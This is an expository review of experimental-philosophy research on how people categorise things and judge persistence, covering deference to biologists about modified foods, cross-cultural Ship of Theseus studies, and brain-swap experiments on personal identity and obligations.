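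Psychologists questioned 435 people aged 5 to 18 in an urban and a rural community in the United States. Even the youngest treated animal categories as natural and artifact categories as more a matter of convention, as adults do. Five-year-olds know very little taxonomy, so they must think of animal kinds as real divisions before they know much about the people who study animals. Participants' beliefs about gender and race depended on both age and community. Five- and seven-year-olds treated gender as a natural category, but among 10- and 17-year-olds, those in the urban community did so less than those in the rural one.

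Adults also broadly agree about which categories have experts. In *Concept Appraisal* (Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, 2021), 399 people rated 160 concepts, including kinds of people, recreations, health conditions, plants and animals. One group rated whether there are experts who could tell you everything you need to know about the category, or whether "everyone is entitled to their opinion". The average ratings were highly reliable, but averages over about 50 people can be reliable even when any two of them agree only weakly. People gave higher ratings for expertise to categories they thought took a long time to learn about (a correlation of 0.67), and lower ratings to those they said they knew well (−0.44).

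This fits Putnam's view that people rely on specialists when they don't know enough themselves. But the question doesn't separate whether experts exist from whether people need them to decide what something is. A person could correctly say that there are experts who know all about dogs and still think she needs nobody's help to decide what is a dog.

People may also believe that a category has a clear boundary when it doesn't. Hampton interviewed people at length about the definitions of eight category terms. Only half of the terms had any feature that every member must have, and people couldn't identify those features. He also cites research in which people too readily believed that common category terms have clear definitions. Their confidence that an expert could find the boundary is therefore poor evidence that it exists.

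### Biologists, shoppers and a supermarket salmon

Nick Braisby tested whether people change their answers to match an expert's in *Deference in Categorisation* (2001). Psychology students at the Open University imagined buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and then reading on the packaging that it was genetically modified. It still looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal. Some students read only this. Others also read that most biologists say, for example, that it is or is not a salmon. A third group read the same claim attributed to most shoppers, who have no special knowledge of genes. If people defer because experts know about a hidden essence, biologists' opinions should sway them and shoppers' opinions should not.

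The table shows the percentage of answers that still called the food by its original name.

| What happened to the food | No opinion given | Biologists say it is | Biologists say it isn't | Shoppers say it is | Shoppers say it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 96 | 88 | 24 | 86 | 64 |
| Half its genes come from the same group (another fish, for a salmon) | 57 | 86 | 23 | 71 | 45 |
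| Half its genes come from outside the group | 53 | 63 | 27 | 44 | 31 |

The biologists' opinion had a large effect. In the top row, nearly everyone called the modified food a salmon or an apple when nobody had given an opinion, but people did so in only about a quarter of answers when biologists had said it wasn't one.

Braisby describes this deference as conditional, because the students agreed with biologists more often when the biologists' view matched what people already tended to think. For food described only as "genetically modified", 88 percent of answers agreed with the biologists when they said yes, and 76 percent when they said no. But most of those who agreed with the yes would have said yes anyway. Compared with the first column, the biologists' no changed many answers, while their yes changed hardly any or even made people slightly more doubtful. This comparison is rough because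 the first column comes from different students.

Some students openly refused to defer to experts. One accepted that biologists could say something was a fruit, but not that they could say something wasn't. Another wrote that the apples we eat are defined by how they look and taste to ordinary people.

The results for shoppers are harder to reconcile with Putnam's theory. In every row, the shoppers' opinion changed students' judgments by more than a third as much as the biologists' opinion did. Braisby concludes that even when people follow the biologists, it may not be because of what biologists know about genes. Part of the effect may come from the design, since each student judged every food twice, once with each opinion, and could see that only the opinion had changed. Shoppers could also count as experts on what people call salmon, even though they can't tell you what is in its cells.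 Hampton argues that many words have an everyday meaning that depends on how people around us use them, even when scientists or lawyers have a stricter definition. On that view, the opinion of most shoppers is relevant evidence about whether a food is salmon.

All four of Braisby's living things were foods, which makes his results less general. As Girgis and colleagues point out, people help produce even natural foods, and a person may feel more entitled to her own opinion about a salmon on her plate than about an elm.

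### Who follows the experts?

Two years later, Braisby used vitamin C, salt, water and soap. In the story about water, the manufacturer has chemically transformed the liquid and had to give it a new formula, but it seems just like water. Students were asked whether such products were still water, salt and so on. Without any expert opinion, they said yes about half the time. Another 60 students learned what most chemists thought. They said yes to an average of 3.0 of the four products when the chemists said yes, and to 0.4 when the chemists said no. A further 60 students learned what shoppers thought instead, and their averages were 1.9 and 1.1. An odd smell or other small change in the product made no reliable difference.

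The students who agreed with the chemists that the liquid was water can't simply have been applying a rule that water is H2O, because the liquid had a new formula. They may have thought that chemists knew which changes to a formula matter, as Putnam would expect. The story's wording may also have encouraged them to agree, because it said that according to most chemists the liquid "is, in fact, water", which presents the chemists' opinion as a discovery.

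Individual students differed widely, which the averages don't show. Thirty of the 60 followed the chemists every time, six never changed their answer, and 22 followed the chemists for some products but didn't agree on which. The other two fit none of these patterns. In the shopper experiment, nine of the 60 students (15 percent) followed the shoppers every time. Braisby subtracts this 15 percent from the 50 percent who always followed the chemists, and concludes that only about 35 percent deferred consistently because of the chemists' expertise. This standard is strict, since someone may have good reasons to defer about salt and water but not about soap. People make soap for washing, and they can judge for themselves whether it washes.

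In *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, Braisby and Hanlon (2010) looked for a reason why some people defer to experts more than others. They gave the stories about modified food and biologists to 20 students and 20 employed people from the neighbourhood. About 53 percent always followed the biologists, 35 percent never did, and the rest sometimes did. All 40 also took a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complicated figures. Psychologists call people who do badly at this "field dependent", because the surrounding figure seems to influence what they see. Among the field-dependent half, 89 percent always followed the biologists, compared with 23 percent of the others.

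In earlier research, field-dependent people were also more easily swayed by a partner when judging how fast a light was flickering. So some of those who deferred to biologists may readily go along with others, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of whether they believe in essences. The test may also partly measure spatial ability instead. The study had only 40 participants, so the link needs to be replicated.

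Answers to one of the additional questions suggest how people understood the biologists. After hearing that most biologists said the food wasn't a salmon, for instance, participants were also asked whether it was a fish. Across the four foods, participants who heard such a denial also denied that the food belonged to the wider group about 43 percent of the time, although the biologists had said nothing about that. When the biologists said that it was a salmon, people almost never denied that it was a fish. Many participants seem to have taken the biologists' denial to mean that something drastic had happened to the food. If so, they were accepting a correction about the facts and then classifying the food themselves, rather than letting biologists decide what "salmon" means.

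### When specialists have several answers

Deferring to specialists can settle what something is when a speaker means to use a word as specialists do and they agree on its use. It has already settled some ordinary cases. Hampton found that people rate whales higher on how typical they are of fish than on whether they are fish, and do the opposite for seahorses. They presumably learned at school which animals biologists count as fish, and they stick to that even though a whale looks more like a fish than a seahorse does.

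Specialists often classify the same thing in different ways. Botanists call a tomato a fruit, while cooks call it a vegetable. Neither is mistaken, so someone who wants to defer to an expert must first decide which one to ask. Hampton reports that 10 percent of people called a mushroom a vegetable and nobody called it a fruit, yet 50 percent agreed that it was "either a fruit or a vegetable". An expert on fungi could explain that a mushroom is the fruiting body of a fungus, but that wouldn't help people decide which of the two everyday words to use.

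The same problem arises within a science. Some biologists define a species by which animals can breed together and others by common ancestry, and the two definitions sometimes group animals differently. Specialists in animal behaviour turned out to have no clear shared concept of behaviour. When specialists disagree like this, deferring to them doesn't give a layperson a single answer.

Some groups have authority over a word for reasons other than knowledge of hidden facts. Hampton writes in *Concepts in Human Adults* that groups "own" certain concepts and maintain their meaning, often with an explicit goal such as fighting prejudice about gender, disability or mental health. A person may adopt such a group's usage out of respect or because she shares its aims. Someone who doesn't share those aims may refuse, and no laboratory test would show who is right.

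Imaginary cases raise a further difficulty, because specialists have never had to classify the thing. When electric scooters appeared on city streets, lawyers could not look up what they were, and someone had to extend the rules. A zoologist who met Rips's mutated bird would be in a similar position. She could report on its genes, organs and young, which would help anyone who was hesitating because they didn't know the facts. But if she then called it a bird, she would be deciding how to use the word, and another zoologist might decide differently. Braisby leaves this difficulty out of his stories, because he always tells people what "most" biologists or chemists think. He could test how far people defer to experts by telling them that biologists are evenly split, or that biologists call the thing a salmon and food inspectors do not.

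## Which boat is the original after every plank has been replaced?

Whether a boat is still the same boat after its owner has replaced every plank is a question about persistence, while most of the earlier questions were about kinds. Philosophers have argued about the boat since antiquity, using the story of the Ship of Theseus.

### One ship, then two

The Greek biographer Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship in which the hero Theseus had sailed home. From time to time they replaced old timbers with sound ones, and philosophers argued about whether it was still the same ship.

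In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes added a second ship. Suppose a man keeps the old planks as the Athenians remove them, and later puts them back together in the same order. Hobbes argued that if the repaired ship is the original, the reassembled one must be too. Two ships would then be numerically the same, which he called absurd. It is absurd because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. If both ships were the original, they would be the same ship, yet one could sink while the other stayed afloat.

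Everyday examples support both answers, the repaired boat and the boat reassembled from the old planks. Drivers think they still have the same car after a mechanic replaces some parts, and a watch is the same watch after a watchmaker takes it apart, cleans it and puts it back together. Philosophers say that the repaired boat has continuity of form with the original and that the reassembled boat has continuity of matter.

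Philosophers disagree about how puzzling it is when the two kinds of continuity conflict. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues quote Smart, who thought the "obvious solution" was that the repaired ship is the original. Scaltsas thought neither kind of continuity always outranks the other, because they conflict so rarely that people's intuitions are imprecise. Wiggins called the case "irreclaimably paradoxical".

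### A rowboat in 22 countries

In 2020, Rose and colleagues published the largest experiment on the puzzle. In their story, John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. He kept the old planks in his shed, and last month he built a second boat from them, following his original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, but they disagree about which boat is Drifter. Andy thinks it is the one with the original planks. Suzy thinks it is the repaired one, because the new planks are just the result of normal maintenance. Participants said whom they agreed with and how certain they were.

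The researchers translated the story into 17 languages and collected answers from 2,722 people in 22 countries. They analysed the answers of the 2,426 who could say which boat had the old planks. Overall, 64 percent chose the repaired boat, but the figure varied widely between samples.

| Sample | People | Chose the repaired boat | Chose the reassembled boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 90 | 82% | 18% |
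| Everyone | 2,426 | 64% | 36% |
| Mongolia | 77 | 50% | 50% |
| Bedouins in Israel | 38 | 37% | 63% |
| Nasa people in Colombia | 56 | 29% | 71% |

In most samples, a majority favoured the repaired boat, usually 60 to 70 percent of participants. In Spain, the United Kingdom, Indonesia and Mongolia, the split was not reliably different from even. Only the Nasa clearly favoured the reassembled boat. A small majority of the Bedouin did too, but that could be chance. Rose and colleagues suggest that people in traditional societies pay more attention to material, and cite earlier research in which speakers of a Mayan language classified objects by material while English speakers classified them by shape. Two groups with 94 members in total are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

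People were about equally certain whichever boat they chose. On a scale from 0 to 100, certainty averaged 78.7 among those who chose the repaired boat and 79.0 among those who chose the reassembled one. Nasa participants used a scale with seven verbal steps instead, and they were also sure of their answer whichever boat they chose. So the minority were probably not confused or guessing.

Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Among those who got none right, 76 percent chose the repaired boat, compared with 73 percent of those who got one right, 59 percent of those who got two and 58 percent of those who got all three. Age, gender and several personality measures did not reliably predict which boat people chose. Rose and colleagues suggest that reflection may make people doubt their intuitions without giving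 them a clear answer. But they compared people with different scores rather than prompting anyone to reflect more, and people who score well may differ in other ways too.

### Torn, or just divided?

Rose and colleagues conclude that the story is a genuine puzzle, meaning that it makes readers ambivalent. They think that everyone's concept of persistence includes continuity of both form and matter, but that people weigh the two differently and then each settle confidently on an answer.

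Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues, in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus*, object that the data show only that people disagree with each other, not that the same person is drawn to both answers, which a paradox would require. They give the example of the novelist who writes as Elena Ferrante. Some people think she is the historian Marcella Marmo, and others think she is the writer Domenico Starnone. Both groups have evidence, and Marmo is certainly not Starnone, but nobody concludes that identity is paradoxical.

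The objection is right about what the experiment measured. A 64–36 split could come from people who were confident in opposite answers or from ambivalent people who each had to pick one boat. The objection also applies to the reflection result. Good reasoners were more evenly divided as a group, but each of them could have been sure of their answer.

Campdelacreu and colleagues think that the high certainty might even suggest that there is no puzzle, except that the rowboat story was a poor way to look for one. They propose a test in three steps, like a good philosophy class:

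1. People judge whether a wall is still the same wall after someone has gradually replaced its bricks.
2. They judge whether a watch is still the same watch after someone has taken it apart and reassembled it.
3. They read about the two ships, having already accepted a principle that favours each.

If people still disagreed confidently at the third step, that would suggest they rank the two principles differently, whereas feeling stuck would be evidence of a real puzzle. But the first two steps might create the conflict that the third is supposed to detect. Someone who would have chosen the repaired ship without hesitation may feel torn only because she has just agreed about the watch.

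In *Two Ships of Theseus*, Dranseika took a simpler approach and added two answers, "both" and "neither". Across five studies, 542 people from the United States and the United Kingdom chose among the four answers, then picked which boat was the better candidate. "Both" was the most common answer in every study, chosen by 44 to 71 percent of people, while "neither" never got more than 7 percent. The studies used different stories and worded "both" differently, and their results on which boat was the better candidate also differed.

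| Story | How the "both" answer was worded | Chose the repaired boat when forced |
|---|---|---|
| Friends borrow Drifter for an outing | There is a sense in which each is Drifter | 66% |
| Friends borrow Drifter for a museum exhibition | There is a sense in which each is Drifter | 50% |
| Friends borrow Drifter for an outing | I feel inclined to say that each is Drifter | 67% |
| Short story about a ship from 1900 | I feel inclined to say that each is the ship | 32% |
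| Short story about a ship from 1900 | It makes sense to say that each is the ship | 43% |

"There is a sense in which each is Drifter" isn't a contradiction, and someone could accept it without feeling torn, just as she accepts that "book" can mean a copy or a work. Agreeing with it is also a polite way to avoid taking sides between Suzy and Andy. "I feel inclined to say" comes closer to expressing ambivalence. In the third study, which used that wording with the outing story, 44 percent chose "both" and 34 percent chose only the repaired boat, a difference that could be due to chance. It is therefore safer to say that a large share of readers, rather than most, are drawn to both answers.

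Other evidence suggests that many people who answered "both" meant it. When they then had to choose one boat in the first study, their median certainty was 65 percent, compared with 90 percent for people who had picked a single boat from the start. In their written reasons, several said they found the question difficult, and one wrote that "this one fizzled my brain". A young man said he had been in the same predicament with his bicycles. Nobody suggested that Drifter was literally one boat in two places.

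People also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the planks were replaced gradually. Many thought this preserved the boat, just as a person survives a hip replacement. But one man compared it to a rock group that gradually loses all its original members and ends up as a covers band. Some people mentioned the years John had spent with the boat and the memories attached to it, rather than its form or matter.

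People who answered "both" did not resolve the conflict the same way in each study, as they should have if people ranked one kind of continuity above the other. Of these people, 27 percent chose the original planks in the two studies about an outing, but 71 percent did so in the fourth. The purpose of the loan may be one reason, since a museum that wants John's first boat has more use for the original planks than friends who want to go rowing. Dranseika took this idea from Wiggins, who suggested that someone looking for an archaeological relic and someone looking for a working ship may pick out different things.

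The short story differs from the others in several ways. It leaves out the two friends, and with them Suzy's argument about normal maintenance. Its ship is 120 years old, and enthusiasts reassemble it, which may make readers think of it as a relic. Dranseika's results show that the 64 percent in the cross-cultural experiment depends partly on the story used, but they don't show which of these differences mattered.

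### Names, descriptions and toy trucks

People's answers also depend on whether the question contains a name or a description. In *Children's Understanding of Proper Names and Descriptions*, the psychologists Marchak and Hall (2022) acted out the puzzle with a toy truck. An experimenter showed participants the truck, which was made of three parts, and said it was hers. She took off one part, set it down on the other side of the table and put an identical new part in its place. When she had replaced all three parts, she assembled the old ones into a second truck. Then she pointed to each truck and asked the same question.

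Sixty undergraduates and 60 five- and six-year-olds each saw four different toys. A third of each group had heard the experimenter call the first truck "Tommy". When she asked them "Is this Tommy?", they usually said yes only to the truck with the old parts. Another third had heard her call it "my truck", and when she asked "Is this my truck?", they usually said yes to both. This makes sense because she owned all the parts, so both trucks were hers.

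The remaining third of participants heard her say that the truck was "called My Truck". Adults treated this as a name and applied it to only one truck, while the five- and six-year-olds treated it as a description and applied it to both. In a second study, 20 seven-year-olds answered like the adults.

Answers to a question such as "Which is Theseus' ship?" could mislead a researcher. If Theseus owned all the planks, someone can truthfully say that both ships are his without believing that either is the ship he started with. Even names are an imperfect test, because people can pass them on. A navy may give a new ship the name of one it has scrapped without anyone thinking that the old ship has come back.

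The adults' preference for Tommy's old parts is the opposite of the majority's answer about Drifter. How long the replacement took may explain part of the difference. John maintained and rowed his boat for thirty years, so it had a history that didn't depend on its planks. The toy had no such history, and someone who watches its three parts cross a table one by one may think the experimenter is just moving it.

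But adults have also favoured the old planks when they only read a story. In an experiment that Marchak and Hall published in 2019, people read about the Ship of Theseus, supposed that the original ship was "X", and rated whether each later ship was X, from 1 (very sure no) to 6 (very sure yes). The ship with the old planks averaged 4.54 and the one with new planks 3.81. Dranseika reanalysed the answers of the 52 participants and found that 42 percent leaned towards yes for both ships, 39 percent only for the one with old planks and 17 percent only for the one with new planks. So although people gave the name "Tommy" to a single truck, many applied "X" to two ships. Some of them may have leaned only slightly, since 4 meant "somewhat sure yes".

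### When the boat no longer works

A boat like Drifter can have its planks replaced, but it can also stop being useful as a boat. In *Persistence Through Function Preservation* (2015), Rose tested whether people consider purpose when they decide whether an individual object has survived. Rose and Nichols later found, with their web-spinning bees, that people consider purpose when they decide what kind an animal belongs to.

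He used an earlier version of the Drifter story and added similar ones about an organism and a rock. In the added stories, a scientist gradually replaced the original's parts and later put the old parts back together. In some versions, only one of the two final objects still did what the original had done. For example, one rowboat sailed smoothly and the other sank after a few minutes, or touching one rock relieved the scientist's eczema and touching the other made it worse. The table shows how 320 people answered on a scale from 1 (the repaired object is the original) to 7 (the reassembled one is).

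| Object | Only the repaired one works | Function not mentioned | Only the reassembled one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat | 2.79 | 3.75 | 5.03 |
| Organism | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 3.27 | 4.16 | 5.75 |

For all three objects, the average answer was on the side of whichever one worked. With the rowboat, people might have assumed that John would not lend his friends a boat that sinks, so Rose ran the experiment again with a story in which the friends only wanted to paint Drifter's portrait. The averages hardly changed (2.78, 3.74 and 4.85).

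The rowboat stories also differed in why John replaced the planks. He was maintaining the boat in the stories where it still worked, but trying and failing to improve it in the stories where it didn't. Readers may think that maintenance preserves a boat better than tinkering does, so function may not explain the whole difference in their judgments.

Rose's later experiments avoid this problem because they have no second object. In one, a rock glows because of microorganisms living on it. They begin to die, so a man breaks the rock into three pieces to let them reach the minerals inside. People rated the result from 1 (the rock has definitely survived) to 7 (it has definitely been destroyed). The average was 3.27 if the pieces glowed and 4.93 if they didn't. When the story was instead about a rock with a new owner, ownership didn't affect the ratings, so people weren't just responding to whatever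 the story mentioned.

In the last experiment, a rock called Zenyte gives off chemicals that feed tiny worms. When the worms begin to die, a biologist hits the rock with a hammer and either dents it or grinds it to dust. This time, higher numbers meant Zenyte had survived.

| What the hammer did | The worms get their chemicals | The worms keep dying |
|---|---|---|
| Dented the rock | 5.26 | 3.53 |
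| Ground it to dust | 5.13 | 3.28 |

People were more inclined to say that Zenyte had survived as useful dust than as a useless, dented rock. Rose concludes that people think objects persist through changes when they keep their function, although he accepts that other things may matter too.

This conclusion depends on what participants meant by "survived". Someone holding the phone she dropped in a bath may say that it didn't survive, meaning that it no longer works. If participants understood the question about the rock this way, they were judging its condition, not whether it still existed. "Zenyte" is also ambiguous, because the story introduces it as the name of a new kind of rock, and dust from that rock is still the same kind of stuff. This could explain why grinding the rock to dust mattered so little, though not why the worms mattered so much. The rowboat experiments are better evidence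 about persistence, since they asked people which of two objects was the original.

### Should philosophers discount these judgments?

Philosophers often criticise theories of persistence for conflicting with common sense. They frequently target four-dimensionalism, the theory that an object has parts spread out in time as well as in space, so that this year's Drifter is only one part of a longer whole. Rose thinks that conflict with common sense is no reason to reject a theory of persistence. If ordinary people judge whether a rock has survived by its purpose, they are assuming that rocks have purposes, a view of nature that modern scientists have given up. He compares their judgments to testimony from a witness who turns out to be relying on a lunatic theory. He argues that philosophers should ignore these judgments, and suspects that doing so would help four-dimensionalists.

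To support this diagnosis, he repeated the glowing rock experiment with 100 people and asked how far they agreed that "Nature is driven to preserve things". Agreement was fairly high, averaging 4.8 out of 7, and it helped predict their ratings of the rock. But people who agreed more were not reliably more influenced by whether the rock still glowed, as they should have been if function matters to people because they believe in a purposeful Nature.

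One can also accept that purpose shapes these intuitions without concluding that they should be discounted. *In defense of teleological intuitions* discusses the possibility, which its abstract describes as very rarely considered, that the intuitions are true. In *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?*, Korman and Carmichael reply to a similar argument by Rose and Jonathan Schaffer about when several things make up a larger one. They doubt that purpose explains people's answers, and they argue that the intuitions might be trustworthy even if it did. They add that philosophers could still reject a theory because it conflicts with the intuitions of metaphysicians, whatever other people think. Rose's own collaborators don't all agree with him either, since *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, by Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, reports that only two of the three want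 to discount such judgments.

Rose's argument is also much stronger for rocks than for rowboats. John built Drifter to be rowed, so people can believe it has a purpose without holding a mistaken theory of nature.

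## Do people think a person survives losing their body or their memories?

A story can separate a person's mind from their body, much as it can separate a boat's form from its planks. Philosophers who follow John Locke think a person goes wherever their memories, character and other distinctive mental traits go. Others think a person stays with their body. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) described the same operation in two ways, and each description seemed to support a different theory.

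### One operation described twice

In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues summarise both descriptions. In one, two people, A and B, are about to exchange all their psychological characteristics. They learn that somebody will then torture one of the two resulting people, and each can say which body should suffer. If A asks for the A-body to suffer and gets his wish, the person in the B-body will remember making that choice and be glad of it. Williams concluded that A should identify himself with his memories and not with his body.

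In the other description, somebody tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after removing your distinctive psychological traits and giving you false memories. Williams thought you should still be afraid, since you would be expecting torture preceded by mental derangement. You would apparently still exist, in your old body, when the pain began.

These verdicts conflict because A's body goes through the same thing in the exchange as yours does in the torture story:

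1. The exchange suggests that A ends up in the B-body.
2. The bodies then belong to two different people, so the person in the A-body is not A.
3. The torture story suggests that people stay in their bodies when they lose their psychology, so the person in the A-body is A.

One might object that the torture story leaves out the other person, B, so Williams linked the two stories by six steps, which a handout from Pomona College quotes. First, A loses his memory. Second, his character changes too. Third, he also gets fictitious memories. Fourth, his new memories and character fit a real person, B. Fifth, they come from B's brain, but B stays as he was. Sixth, B gets A's psychology in return. If A should fear the torture after the first step, it is hard to say which later step should end his fear, and the sixth changes only what happens to B.

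Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) compares this series to a spectrum of colours. Some shades between red and orange are neither, but the ends are still red and orange. In the same way, A might clearly survive amnesia and clearly leave his body in the full exchange, with no definite answer for the cases in between. Williams replied that survival is all or nothing, appealing to fear to support this. He trusted the reaction to the torture story more and favoured the view that a person stays with their body.

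Williams also noticed that he had told the torture story in the first person and the exchange in the third. Much of the later discussion has been about what to make of this difference, according to Ninan's *Williams on the Self and the Future* (2021). Whether the wording already assumes that the person survives may matter more. Schwenkler and colleagues point out that a storyteller who calls both a boy and an old general "he" has already described them as one individual. "He will torture you tomorrow" does the same, because it uses "you" for the person in pain before the reader has decided who that is.

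### Transplants and painful injections

In 2005, Blok, Newman and Rips tested the idea that a person survives if their psychology does. People tended to judge that a patient survived a brain transplant if the patient's memories and other mental traits were preserved, but not if those traits were lost. Rips and colleagues also described a man named Jack, whose brain surgeons put in a robot. People tended to say that he was still Jack only if the brain kept his memories.

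Nichols and Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about personal identity*, repeated the transplant experiment with a scale from 0 to 9. Agreement that the patient survived averaged 5.95 when the patient's memories were preserved and 4.09 when they were all lost. The 1.86-point difference was statistically reliable, but both averages are close to the midpoint of 4.5. The lower average could come from people who leaned slightly towards "no" or from two groups with opposing views.

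People favoured psychology more clearly when asked a general question. When Nichols and Bruno asked what is required for a future person to be the same person as you, over 70 percent of participants mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality. Over 80 percent rejected the statement that this future person "doesn't need to have any of your memories". But "the same person" can also mean a similar person, and Finlay and Starmans, in *Not the same same* (2022), question whether several recent papers that claimed to study numerical identity did.

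Nichols and Bruno also adapted the torture story. Participants imagined an operation that would permanently eliminate their thoughts, memories and personality traits, after which doctors would have to give them a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain". The results were the same whether the stories were told in the first or third person, so point of view does not explain them, contrary to Williams's suspicion.

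The transplant and injection stories contradict each other less directly than Williams's two descriptions do. In the transplant story, the surgeons destroy the patient's old body, so if she also loses her memories, she has kept neither. In the injection story, she keeps her body. Someone who thinks that keeping either the body or the memories is enough for survival can consistently say that the patient survives the operation before the injections but not the failed transplant. Williams's exchange poses a problem for this view, because both resulting people would qualify as A.

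Nichols and Bruno report that people mostly continued to emphasize psychology after considering a concrete case that gave them conflicting intuitions. However, *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* points out that when Nichols and Bruno asked participants whether psychological or bodily continuity matters more for survival, the majority for psychology was not reliably different from an even split.

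### Most people said they would survive

*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* also describes two larger experiments on Williams's puzzle. In the first, the researchers analysed answers from 733 Americans, who each read one of eight stories. In each story, a patient had either a brain transplant or a treatment that wiped the brain. The procedure either succeeded or failed, and the patient either did or didn't receive painful injections afterwards. The researchers intended that neither the patient's psychology nor their body would continue if the procedure failed. Participants answered yes or no to "Do you survive the procedure?" or, if the story included injections, to whether they would feel the pain.

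In all eight groups, most people gave the answer that counted as surviving. In the stories without injections, more people gave that answer when the operation succeeded than when it failed. Success made no reliable difference in the stories with injections.

The researchers had expected pain to make people more willing to say that they survived a successful operation, but pain made people more willing to say they survived only when the operation failed. They suggest that pain cancels the effect of failure, but they can't explain why. The change of question may partly explain the result, since people who read about injections weren't asked whether they survived. They may have assumed that a conscious patient who gets a painful injection will feel it.

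The second experiment had 1,109 participants after exclusions and tested three other explanations. One was that people think they survive as long as their stream of consciousness continues, even without their memories. The researchers therefore added a sentence to the failure stories saying that no stream of consciousness connected the patient's mental states before and after the operation. Most people still said that they survived, about as often as before. The sentence also made no reliable difference when the brain-wiping operation succeeded.

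Another explanation was that participants were deferring to the doctors, who tell the patient that the operation is the "only chance for survival" and so seem to believe it can save her. Replacing the doctors with scientists who had no interest in whether she survived made no reliable difference either. This is a weaker test of deference than Braisby's experiments with modified food, in which participants read what most biologists thought.

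Finally, people may say "I survive" because they find it hard to imagine that an operation could bring a new person into existence. To make this easier to imagine, the researchers gave the patient who wakes up a separate name. The name led fewer people to say that this patient would feel the pain after a failed brain-wiping operation, but it had no reliable effect in the other three stories. When the researchers asked participants directly whether they were the named patient, without using the word "survive", 62.5 percent said yes and more than a third said no.

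The word "survive" may account for much of the agreement. A surgeon who says "she survived" means that the patient is alive, whatever has happened to her memory. Participants who understood the question this way would say yes even if they thought a different person had woken up.

The researchers also excluded more than half of their recruits, 784 out of 1,517 in the first experiment and 1,202 out of 2,311 in the second, mostly for failing a question about what the story said. They argue that such losses are normal for difficult stories. They note that 33 and 44 percent of students misunderstood the injection story in Nichols and Bruno's study, and that excluding those students didn't change the pattern. But if some of the new stories were harder to follow than others, the people left in each group may have differed in more than the story they read.

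### Who goes to prison after a brain swap?

Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) asked about debts and punishments in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, partly to find out how seriously people mean it when they call someone a different person. In their first experiment, 289 people read about a patient whose brain surgery left her either unable to swim or without a moral conscience. Participants saw losing her conscience as the bigger change to who she was, but this did not affect what they thought she owed. Overall, 87 percent said she still had to repay a loan, and 92 percent said she still had to pay a speeding ticket.

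In the next experiment, surgeons swap the brains of Jane and Anne after a car crash. Jane owes $2,000, and participants decided how much the bank should take from Jane's old account and how much from Anne's. Of the 257 people who thought someone should pay, 50 percent took it all from Jane's account and 21 percent took it all from Anne's. Protzko and colleagues count the first group as believing that the debt follows Jane's body. But someone who thinks Jane now lives in Anne's body may also think Jane still owns her old account and should pay from it.

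A larger study avoided this difficulty by asking about the two patients themselves. In its scenario, a court fines John $2,000 for cheating on his taxes and sentences him to 20 months in prison. Surgeons then swap his brain with Adam's. The researchers recruited 1,500 American adults and analysed the answers of the 77 percent who understood that the man with John's brain would know John's PIN and remember his spouse's birthday. The table shows how many of them assigned everything to one man.

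| What people assigned | Only to the man with John's brain | Only to the man with John's body |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the $2,000 | 35% | 26% |
| Serving the prison sentence | 41% | 11% |
| Using the car | 25% | 13% |
| Sharing a bed with the spouse | 26% | 21% |

Many of the others divided things between the two men. They may have thought that each man was partly John, been unsure, or thought that sharing was fair. The answers also varied with what was at stake. If people had only been working out which man was John, they should have sent the same man to prison and to John's car.

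In a third study, another 1,500 adults decided either who should pay the fine or who could use the remaining days on a gym membership one patient had bought before the crash. Again, some people decided based on the mind, some based on the body, and some compromised between the two. Calling the operation a body swap instead of a brain swap had no consistent effect.

For both the fine and the gym membership, people who thought it followed the mind tended to believe less in essences. The scale measuring this belief included items such as whether a violent criminal's heart could make its recipient a little more violent. This belief differs from the belief that tigers have a hidden nature. Better-educated people were more likely to think the gym membership followed the mind, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

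Protzko and colleagues compared 679 laypeople with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. They also asked directly where John is if the two patients are in different recovery rooms. Among the professionals, 40 percent put him in the room with his old body, compared with 32 percent of the laypeople. The professionals were also more likely to make the patient with his old body pay the fine. Protzko and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the professionals' work, since a bank can check a customer's body more easily than his mind.

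Across both groups, people's answers about where John was correlated moderately with their answers about the fine (0.45) and about who had to fulfil his work contract (0.44). Beliefs about identity therefore seem to influence who people think should pay the fine or fulfil the contract, but other considerations could also matter a great deal.

### Bias, two concepts or a low bar for survival

Some philosophers conclude from Williams's stories that people's judgments about personal identity are biased. They mainly suspect a framing effect, in which the way a case is presented changes people's judgments even though the relevant facts stay the same. For example, people prefer an operation with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Omoge (2023), in *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity*, describes Nichols's related worry that imagination responds in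 a peculiar way to thought experiments that use "I".

Nobody has shown that an irrelevant feature of this sort produces the conflict. Switching between first and third person made no difference, and the conflict that a bias was supposed to explain did not appear in the larger experiments. Researchers tested only a few features, though, and the odd effect of the injections could still be due to a bias.

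Tierney and colleagues think that people have two concepts of a person, one based on psychological traits and the other closer to the idea of a living organism. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which participants read either that a person's core identity changes greatly around the end of college or that it stays much the same. Those who read that it changes thought they would deserve less punishment now for cheating on an exam a year ago, but not for cheating a week ago. Other participants imagined having a root canal in a week or a year, and what they had read didn't reliably affect how anxious they felt.

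Tierney and colleagues explain this by how people imagine the future. People can easily picture themselves in a dentist's chair without thinking about what their personality will be like by then, so a concept based on traits plays little part. But a single concept could produce the same results. Someone may believe that she is the same person who cheated and that people who have changed deserve leniency, while still expecting to feel the dentist's drill.

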